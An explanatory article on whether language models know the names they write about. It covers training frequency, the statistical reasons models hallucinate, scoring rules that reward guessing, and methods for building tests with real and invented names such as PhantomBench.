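# Does the Model Know This Name? Telling Real Entities from Plausible Inventions in Language-Model Answers

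## What it means for a language model to know a name

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. These systems answer questions about particular people, places, books, events and species in confident, well-written prose, whether or not the thing exists. When a model states something false as fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*. Underlying this problem is the narrower question of how to tell whether a model has learned something about the thing a name refers to, or is only writing the sort of text that would suit such a name.

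*Computational Methods in Systems Biology* is a real conference title, while *Methods in Intelligent Human* is an invented one from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a collection of more than 60,000 invented names and terms. Jung and Gonen joined a fragment common in conference titles ("Methods in") to a rarer one ("Intelligent Human"), then checked that the result appeared nowhere in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. An encyclopedia entry for either title could begin "an international conference at which researchers present new computational techniques and their applications". It could then give a founding year, a host city and a publisher for the proceedings and read just as smoothly, though no year or city could be right for the invented title. Jung and Gonen print the answer that Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, gave about the invented title as an example of a model failing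 to abstain, that is, to decline or say that it does not know.

### From tokens to stored knowledge

The smoothness comes from the way a model produces text:

1. The software cuts the text so far, including the user's question, into *tokens*: common words whole, rarer ones in pieces.
2. It turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The multipliers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, are the model's *weights*, or parameters.
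3. Out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position.
4. The software picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one at random in line with the probabilities (sampling).
5. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

The probability of a whole passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product of single steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

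No step in this loop consults a register of things that exist. After "Methods in Intelligent Human is an", the word "international" is a good continuation because it is a good continuation after almost any conference title. (There is also a statistical argument that models trained this way will make some errors of this kind.)

The weights come from training, in which software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After training on enough sentences that link Dante to Florence, the model gives "Florence" a high probability after the words "Dante's birthplace is the city of". The fact exists as a tendency of the whole network to favour the right continuation, not as an entry that somebody could read. *Stored knowledge* means what a model can state from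 its weights, without search or supplied documents.

That still leaves open which prompts the model has to answer correctly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set two thresholds for facts taken from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* the fact if it supplies the answer in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one of two prompts. Both prompts show the original passage up to the point where the answer would come, but one has the model complete the sentence and the other puts a question in its place. The model *knows* the fact only if it also supplies the answer more than half the time on each of four questions without that passage: two phrasings that ask where Oasis first played, and two that ask who first played at the Boardwalk. So a model can hold a fact in its weights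 and still fail to produce it when a user asks.

### Familiar, obscure and invented names

An *entity* is a particular thing with a name, such as a person, a place, an event, a work or a species. A *familiar name* belongs to a real entity that appears often in the training text, and an *obscure name* belongs to one that appears rarely. An *invented name* is a plausible name that somebody made up for a test, and it refers to nothing.

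Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 entities, and scored each entity by the share of models that could state a specific, correct fact about it. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI, scored 1.00. International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists averaged 0.12, or about four models in 36. Invented people, introduced by the same kind of one-line description, scored at most 0.02.

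Familiar and obscure names differ only in degree. The difference depends on training text that most developers keep private, so outsiders estimate it from sources such as Wikipedia page views or counts in public corpora. Whether a name is real or invented is a clear-cut fact, but a model's weights may barely reflect it when the name is obscure, since a name that occurred twice in trillions of tokens has had little chance to affect them. Jung and Gonen compared how models behave on invented names and on rare real ones, and concluded that invented names can stand in for rare ones in tests. This is convenient for testers, because rare facts are laborious to check, whereas anything a model says about an invented thing is wrong by construction. The similarity also creates a difficulty, because a model that declined to answer about every name with only a faint trace in its weights would seldom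 describe an invented conference, but would also deny knowing many real mathematicians.

### Four meanings of "knowing"

"The model knows this name" can mean four separate things, and tests that look alike often measure different ones.

The weakest sense of knowing a name requires only that the name look well formed. *Methods in Intelligent Human* barely meets this standard. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate a sample, and the raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented entities seemed less specific. If a model writes fluently about a name, that shows only that it can handle names of that form.

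*Recognition* is the ability to tell that a name belongs to a real entity. It may come with little or no factual knowledge of that entity, as when a person is sure they have heard of a town but couldn't place it on a map.

A model may also be able to state a specific fact about the entity. Li and Shi judge this strictly. Another language model acts as judge and gives credit only for a fact that is true of this particular entity, that nobody could guess, and that does not follow from the description in the question. They call the result a recognition score, though it counts facts. The rule against guessing matters because a model can guess correctly without knowing anything about the entity. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, noticed that models can use the look of a name to answer questions about nationality, and that they tend to give the most common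 answer, such as "red", when the question is about a colour.

Finally, the model may be able to report which of these holds, for example that it recognises the name but has no facts about it. The early evidence is discouraging. Li and Shi found that models' reports about themselves followed how well known a name is in general, rather than what the particular model could state.

The clearest demonstration that a model can have one of these abilities without the other uses ordinary words. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a definition and 21 attempts to produce the word. For the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Yet it picked "unilateralism" out of four options in every ordering, and when told that the word begins with *u*, it produced the word in all 20 samples. The experimenters also rejected its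 wrong answer and let it name the word, report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, or say that it did not know the word. The model replied that it did not know the word.

Across the six models, in English, failures in which the model could still pick out the right word outnumbered failures in which it could not by about 11 to 1. Models picked out some of those words by inference from the definition, since they chose a near miss in 28 to 41 per cent of cases when it replaced the right word. The effect of hints is stronger evidence that the models knew the word. Giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over a plain retry, and giving a wrong letter lowered it below the retry, though Xia and colleagues grant that the model may be building the word from the clues instead of retrieving it. It would be wrong to apply the 11 to 1 ratio to people and places, because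 they deliberately left out proper names and their task runs from description to word, while a test of names runs from name to description.

### Why frequency matters

Each time a name appears in training, the model's weights are adjusted slightly to make the surrounding text more likely. A few names appear very often and most appear rarely, a pattern called the long tail. Two studies released in late 2022 and published in 2023 measured how this imbalance affects what models know.

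In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text is public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, the largest of these models, rose from 25 per cent with about ten such documents to above 55 per cent with ten thousand. This does not seem to be because rare questions are harder, since people given the background text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model from scratch after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that having more relevant documents causes the higher accuracy.

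Documents that mention only one of the two entities are a poor substitute for documents that mention both. When the question and answer entities appeared together fewer than five times, the count for either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy. A name can therefore be common in the training text while a given fact about it is rare. Li and Shi's results are consistent with this. People listed as authors on the GPT-5 system card scored only 0.09, although the document is widely read.

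Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, many of them about little-known entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15 and 16 per cent correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19 per cent. Increasing model size mostly improved accuracy on popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues did find that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that they estimated a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy.

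Later work contradicts part of that account. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, encode 95 to 98 per cent of them but still have difficulty recalling them. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Recall rose by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones when the model wrote out intermediate reasoning first. However, even a little-read Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, so these results don't show how much a model stores about someone who has no page.

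Larger models know more rare facts, and the relationship is regular enough to estimate a model's parameter count from what it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this for closed models, using questions graded by obscurity.

### Earlier tests on people

In a quiz round broadcast by the American radio network NPR (2015), two contestants heard sets of three Wikipedia page titles and had to spot the invented one in each. In one set, "hotel toilet paper folding" and "toilet paper orientation" were real articles, and "toilet paper bunching technique" was the fake. The first contestant to answer was right on two of the six questions, which is what blind guessing would give. When "Batman songs" turned out to be a fake, a contestant objected that Batman songs exist. They do, but Wikipedia had no article with that title. A tester who asks a model about titles also has to distinguish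 whether a title exists from whether the thing it describes exists.

In the game arXiv vs. snarXiv, players try to pick the real physics paper title from a pair. One title comes from arXiv, where physicists post their papers, and the other from a program that combines the field's vocabulary at random. In the first six months, players made more than 750,000 guesses and got 59 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from chance. Many of the real titles that players most often took for fakes were clumsy. Only 26 per cent of guesses on "Heterotic on Half-flat" were correct. The program's titles were more grammatical than the physicists', so a player who judged by fluency alone would have got titles like that one wrong.

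Psychologists used the same idea to build a questionnaire. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes 150 items in ten categories, from historical names to consumer products. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In every category, 3 of the 15 items do not exist. Earlier researchers had mostly counted claims to know the false items. Paulhus and colleagues compared those with claims to know the real ones, which let them score knowledge separately from a general readiness to say yes. In a pilot with 44 students, the knowledge score correlated 0.48 with an IQ test, and the readiness score correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. The measure of over-claiming still worked when respondents were warned that some items were false.

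In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023), at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5, hoping to capture the model's tendency to supply false information. GPT-3.5 scored perfectly on both attempts, so Speed dropped the test as not useful for that purpose. The scores are limited evidence that the model can tell real names from invented ones, because the real items came from a published list of what culturally literate Americans should know. Nearly all were familiar names, and the test included few of the obscure ones, which are hardest to tell from inventions. The questionnaire had also been in print for twenty years and may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, though Speed did not consider this a major concern for her tests. It also collects only ratings, and a model can correctly mark "choraline", one of the false items, as unfamiliar and still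 describe its chemical properties to a user who asks what they are.

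## Why a plausible invented name can look as likely as a real one

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a tester could measure a name's probability instead of asking the model about it. A familiar name that appeared in training should score higher than an invented one, but an obscure real name can easily fail to, because the score depends on how common the words are as well as on whether they appeared together in training.

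### Probability reflects wording as well as memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and On-Line Methods in Machine Learning". DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". The table shows how a model that has not memorized the real title could assign a higher probability to the made-up one. The probabilities are illustrative, and each word counts as one token.

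| Real title | Probability | Made-up title | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.002 | Algebraic | 0.001 |
| and | 0.01 | Methods | 0.1 |
| On-Line | 0.0005 | in | 0.5 |
| Methods | 0.1 | Interactive | 0.001 |
| in | 0.5 | Machine | 0.02 |
| Machine | 0.2 | Learning | 0.9 |
| Learning | 0.9 | | |
| **Product** | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | **Product** | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The made-up title is ten times as likely as the real one. The old-fashioned spelling "On-Line" divides the real title's probability by 2,000. The real title is also one word longer, and every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. A tester could correct for length by taking the geometric average per token, which reverses the order here (0.037 for the real title and 0.031 for the made-up one), but neither order depends on which dissertation exists.

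If the real title had appeared many times in the training data, the model might give "On-Line" a probability of 0.9 after "Probabilistic and". That change alone would make the real title 1,800 times more likely, putting it well ahead of the invented one. So wording can decide which name is more likely when the real one is obscure, but memory outweighs it when the real one is familiar.

Invented names of organisations can mislead in the same way. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded "PGGB" as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". Each word is common and the initials fit, but no such body exists.

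Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the fact. Variant spellings and middle initials can similarly split a real person's probability across several versions of the name.

### When comparing probabilities works

Probability is much more informative when two texts differ only in whether the model has seen them. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested this on 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. He took 600 sentences from blog posts that were too recent for the models to have read, and trained each model on them one, two or three times. He then paired each studied sentence with a *foil*, a sentence the model had not seen, and compared the model's *loss* on the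 two. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so more likely text has a lower loss. The model passed a trial if its loss was lower on the studied sentence.

Almost all the models scored very high after one exposure, and all were nearly perfect after two or three. They still did well when the foil was a paraphrase or differed by one word, such as "duty" for "obligation".

Orhan also used badly matched pairs, which are closer to the problem with names. At first the models assigned higher probability to ordinary sentences than to strings of random words. After one exposure to a set of random strings, they assigned higher probability to those strings instead. Orhan then trained one model, GPT-J, on news text, and its ability to pick the studied strings over ordinary sentences dropped sharply. It could still tell studied random strings from unstudied ones, so it had kept a memory of them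 that the comparison with ordinary text no longer revealed. Similarly, a model may remember an awkward real title but still assign higher probability to a smooth invention.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The models were trained on the exact sentences shortly before the test, whereas a name seen early in training is followed by a vast amount of other text. However, when Orhan continued training GPT-J for 100,000 updates, the model retained its recognition of well-matched sentences much better than its ability to complete them. A comparison also shows only which of two texts is more familiar to the model, and both or neither may be real.

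A model's familiarity with a name also doesn't show that the thing named exists. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to estimate how familiar a model is with a statement. Its cities include Bikini Bottom, a fictional city that models have probably read about often, and "Norminsk", an invented name that imitates the letter pairs of real ones. A good measure of familiarity should put Bikini Bottom well above Norminsk, though neither is a real city.

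### From sorting statements to writing them

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone keyboard, but if a model writes such sentences unprompted, nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and colleagues generalise this into an argument that a model trained only on true statements will still write false ones. They do so by linking writing to a simpler task, which they call *is-it-valid*:

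1. Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements.
2. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
3. Use the language model to sort them. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the statement valid. Otherwise label it an error.

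Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this procedure mislabels, and err the chance that a statement the model writes is false. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The second, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that statements above the threshold make up and their share of the training distribution. It measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

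The two mistakes the procedure can make show where the factor of two comes from. An error that the procedure accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the procedure rejects valid statements that make up 10 per cent of the training text and therefore 5 per cent of the test. If δ is zero, 10 per cent of the model's output also consists of statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must be errors.

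With questions added, the first correction becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong replies for any question. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the procedure mislabels 20 per cent of items and δ is 0.03, then err is at least 2 × 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.03, or about 0.36, which means the model would give a false date at least 36 per cent of the time.

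δ should be small after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If raising or lowering the probability of all statements above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, training should already have made that change.

The inequality holds in only one direction, so a model that sorts well may still write falsehoods. It also applies only to sorting by a cut-off on raw probability, which is a crude test, as the two dissertation titles show. A model might do much better if asked whether a name is real. A high err_iiv therefore implies that the model writes false statements, but it does not show that the model cannot recognise them.

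### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. Read in the day-month order they had asked for, its answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. The model could not have worked it out from patterns in other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate*, the share of facts that appear exactly once in training.

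The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new equals the share of items so far that appeared only once, called the singleton rate. Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday 900 times and the birthdays of 100 other people once each. The singleton rate is 100 out of 1,000 mentions, or 10 per cent, so the next mention has an estimated 10 per cent chance of concerning somebody new. About 10 per cent of a calibrated model's output will therefore be birthdays that were not in the text, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

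By the same logic, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20 per cent of them. The exact bound for N training examples, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term can put the bound well below the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the bound is 18 per cent for 100 million examples but 8 per cent for one million.

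Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on facts about films, such as the director and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 50 per cent. The slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

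Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older neural models on synthetic biographies. For T5-small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, though early repetition helped them a little. The direction of the main effect seems reliable, but a singleton rate won't predict a particular model's error rate. The study also isn't a fully independent check, since Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

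Titles of books and articles do not fit the theory well. Kalai and Vempala observed that most publications appear several times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet chatbots became notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

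### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but not lose one. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

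OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

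Kalai and colleagues propose to state such a penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt cancels from both sides, leaving p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2) and 0.9 to 9 points. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. At 80 per cent, its expected score is 0.2 points and it should answer.

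In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A model can apply the threshold only if it has a reasonable estimate of p.

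This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which methods look worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that accuracy benchmarks are why today's models guess, since nobody has compared models developed under the two kinds of scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about benchmarks and adds another possible cause. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and training on their ratings can pass that preference on to the model.

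### Abstention and limited memory

A model can escape the is-it-valid bound by abstaining. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about a birthday, although its training text always gave a date, never states a falsehood. Its only reply never appeared in the training text, so δ is 1. The sorting procedure rejects every date, true or false, so err_iiv is 0.5. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 1, which is just below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero.

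For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Later training can break the calibration the bound relies on, and GPT-4 became less calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning. The birthday result also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Names fit this assumption less well because the parts of a real name or title usually belong together for some reason. A model may therefore be able to reject an odd combination it has never seen.

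A model that abstains on everything is useless, though, and to abstain selectively it must remember which names it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study how much memory this requires. They consider a random set of facts among a far larger number of plausible claims. The system has perfect training data and may treat every claim outside the set as false, so its only limitation is memory.

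Guo and Li study a system that must report a confidence for each claim and whose errors are measured by the standard logarithmic loss. They prove that the system uses memory best when it gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and gives the remaining fraction q of false claims the same confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, q is 2⁻ᵇ, so one false claim in eight gets the high confidence with three bits, and about one in a thousand with ten. No confidence cut-off can remove these claims without removing the facts too. A system that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept fewer false claims with the same memory, but only by rejecting more true ones.

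The experiments roughly match the theory. Small networks trained to recognise 15,145 random strings scored some unseen strings as highly as the ones they were meant to recognise. Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers), came within 14 to 22 per cent of the theoretical minimum for memory.

The theory can't give a false-alarm rate for any particular chatbot, because random strings and ISBNs have less structure than names, and nobody knows how many bits a commercial model uses for names. But it could explain the invented references that the singleton rate doesn't, because even a title that appears many times in training has to share the model's limited capacity. It also suggests that errors on invented names may be fully confident but rare, so a small test can easily miss them. If a model accepted one invented name in eight, a tester who tried only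 five would see no errors about half the time.

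## Choosing real names and inventing false ones for a test

A test needs both real and invented names, because with only one kind a model could score perfectly by accepting every name or rejecting every name. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia and also asked them to describe things that do not exist. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B described only 13 per cent of the invented things, but it refused to answer 83 per cent of the Wikipedia questions. Mistral-7B refused only 8 per cent of the questions but described 86 per cent of the invented things.

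Building the two sets takes four steps:

1. Draw real names across a range of familiarity.
2. Invent false names of the same kinds and forms.
3. Check that the false names refer to nothing.
4. Check that nothing except knowledge separates the two sets.

### Drawing the real names

A tester who writes down whatever names come to mind will collect mostly familiar ones. It is better to measure familiarity first and then draw a fixed number of names from each level.

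Jung and Gonen counted how often each name appears in Dolma, the public collection of 3.4 billion documents that they used to build PhantomBench. Their common names appear at least 500 times and their rare ones no more than 15 times. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, used Google result counts for bacterial species, which ranged from 118 million for *Escherichia coli* down to 4 for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*.

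Bang and colleagues used the links between Wikipedia pages. They ranked 44,754 pages by harmonic centrality, which for a page x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other pages y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of clicks that leads from y to x. A page one click away adds 1 to the total and a page four clicks away adds 0.25. They divided the ranking into ten levels and drew 500 pages from each.

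Corpus counts are probably the best of these measures, because models learn from text, not from clicks or searches. But a count for a personal name combines everyone who has that name, and of the models Jung and Gonen tested, only OLMo-7B is known to have trained on that version of Dolma. A rough measure is enough for most tests, since it only needs to show whether the results change between the best-known and least-known names.

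### Inventing the false names

PhantomBench invents technical terms and entities by different methods. For terms, a program cuts real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the start of one to the end of another, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with these blended words or with words from other terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

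Each invented entity name joins a frame, a two- or three-word sequence that recurs within a category, to a rarer fragment from the same category. Examples are "Methods in Intelligent Human" and, for historical events, "Battle for Wagner". If the frame begins or ends with a preposition or an article, the rarer fragment goes next to that word. The program places words by rule, regardless of meaning, so some names are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". The source names cover festivals, elections, accidents, creative works and places, but Jung and Gonen left out people for privacy reasons.

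Münch and colleagues wanted to know how realistic a false name has to be before a model accepts it. They made 200 names for bacteria, 50 by each of four methods:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species | *Temporibacter coli* |

Fifty-seven models were then asked to rate their own knowledge of each name, and could answer "NA". Overall, 34 per cent of responses indicated at least limited knowledge. Individual models ranged from 0.5 per cent for gpt-5-nano to 92 per cent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct.

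A grading like this is more informative than one overall rate, because a model can reject "Amber Field" just by noticing that it isn't Latin. But a tester can't treat every statement about a half-real name as pure invention. If a model says that *Mycobacterium ferrum* is rod-shaped, it has described the real genus correctly.

Bang and colleagues also invented names in two ways. The first method swaps words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria or medicines, and produces 2,000 false names in each group. In the second, two language models propose names for businesses, events and products, and a third model combines their proposals. They used several models because results depended on which model had invented the names. Mistral Nemo, for example, accepted its own inventions less often than names invented by other models.

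GPT-4o described 66 per cent of the swapped names as if they were real, but only 19 per cent of the names that models had invented. The two sets cover different subjects, so the way the names were made may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a false-alarm rate (the share of invented names that a model accepts) means little unless the tester also reports how they made the names.

### Checking that the false names do not exist

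Recombining pieces of real names often produces another real name. Jung and Gonen generated 109,573 candidates and searched Dolma for exact matches in four styles of capitalisation. They found 31,001 of the candidates, or 28 per cent, and discarded them. Nearly a fifth of the discarded names appeared more than a thousand times. After limiting how often any frame could recur, they had 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

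Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on a subset of 2,260 names. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched Google for each name and flagged 104, or 4.6 per cent, as existing. Gemini also wrote variants of each name with the same meaning, and Jung and Gonen searched Dolma for those. They found at least one variant for 156 names, or 6.9 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because in 13 of the 42 cases they inspected by hand, the variant referred to something different.

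If 4.6 per cent of a set of "invented" names were real, a model with perfect knowledge would seem to have a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent, enough to matter when comparing very good models. The effect was small in PhantomBench, where removing the flagged names changed hallucination rates by at most 1.1 percentage points in the first check and 1.7 in the second.

Exact matching can also miss a real thing that has a slightly different name. A search of Dolma found no match for "Ava Tropical depression", but a cyclone called Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. A model that describes that storm has made a sensible guess at what the user meant, but a strict judge would count the answer as a hallucination. A tester should therefore search for the distinctive part of a name as well as the full name.

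The best way to check that an invented name isn't real depends on the kind of name. Bang and colleagues checked their invented species against ITIS, a database of species names, and their invented businesses and events with a web search. According to the project page *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, none of the 200 invented bacterial names appears in the NCBI, LPSN or ATCC databases. For bacteria, databases like these are safer than a web search. *Qipengyuania sphaerica* is a real species with only five Google results, and a hasty tester could easily take it for an invention. Databases have gaps too, so it is best to reject a candidate if it appears in either a database or a web search.

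An invented name may also become real later. *Bacterial nomenclature in the era of genomics* proposes naming new bacteria with meaningless, Latin-looking words. Combining the openings of Latin words with common endings gives nearly 75,000 such words, and pairing them gives more than five billion possible species names. *Addressing the sublime scale of the microbial world* reports that biologists have already used a name-generating program to name more than 650 candidate groups of bacteria found in chickens. A tester should therefore record the date of each check that an invented name is not in use.

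### Checking that only knowledge separates the sets

If the invented names look odd, a model can reject them without knowing any of the real ones. Jung and Gonen had two raters score 60 invented entities and 12 rare real ones from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for specificity, meaning how much a name sounds like a proper name rather than a general category. The invented names averaged 3.71 for plausibility and 2.64 for specificity, while the real ones averaged 4.29 and 3.62.

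Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. With just 12 real names, though, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and the invented names may well look slightly less natural. Invented terms scored higher than real ones for plausibility, 3.89 against 3.50, but the two raters barely agreed about terms.

Jung and Gonen found that models were more likely to describe an invented name as real when it closely resembled the real name it was based on, and when a language model gave it a higher probability. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but they were in the same direction in all seven models. A test that uses implausible invented names will therefore make a model seem better at recognising names than it is.

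As a precaution, the tester can check whether real and invented names can be told apart without any knowledge of them. One way is to train a small classifier on features such as length, number of words, capital letters and endings, and measure its AUROC on names it has not seen. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. A value near 0.5 means that these features do not separate the two groups, and a value of 0.8 means that the names need rewriting. A person who knows nothing about the subject can try the same task, and will notice grammatical errors that the classifier misses.

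The subject of the names can also make results misleading. In *HalluLens*, Google's Gemma models refused every question about medicines, so their rate of accepting invented ones was 0 per cent, the best possible score. They would presumably have refused questions about real medicines too. A test therefore needs to include both real and invented names for each subject and ask the same questions about both.

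### Invented names as a substitute for rare ones

Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates in 64 settings (eight models, four types of question and two sets of names) to show that invented names can stand in for rare ones. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.777 with those for rare names, but only at 0.306 with those for common names.

The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, including admitting ignorance, asking for context and suggesting that the user meant something else. They measured how much the mix of types differed between two groups of names, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

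This correlation is good evidence that a model or question that produces more caution about invented names will also produce more caution about rare ones, but it doesn't show that the rates are equal. Suppose a model abstains on 80, 60 and 40 per cent of invented names under three types of question, and on 40, 30 and 20 per cent of rare names. The correlation is 1, although the model abstains twice as often on the invented names. Invented names can therefore help a tester compare models, but they can't show how often a model is wrong about rare names. A recognition test also needs real rare names because it measures how differently the model treats them from invented ones.

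### Keeping the names fresh

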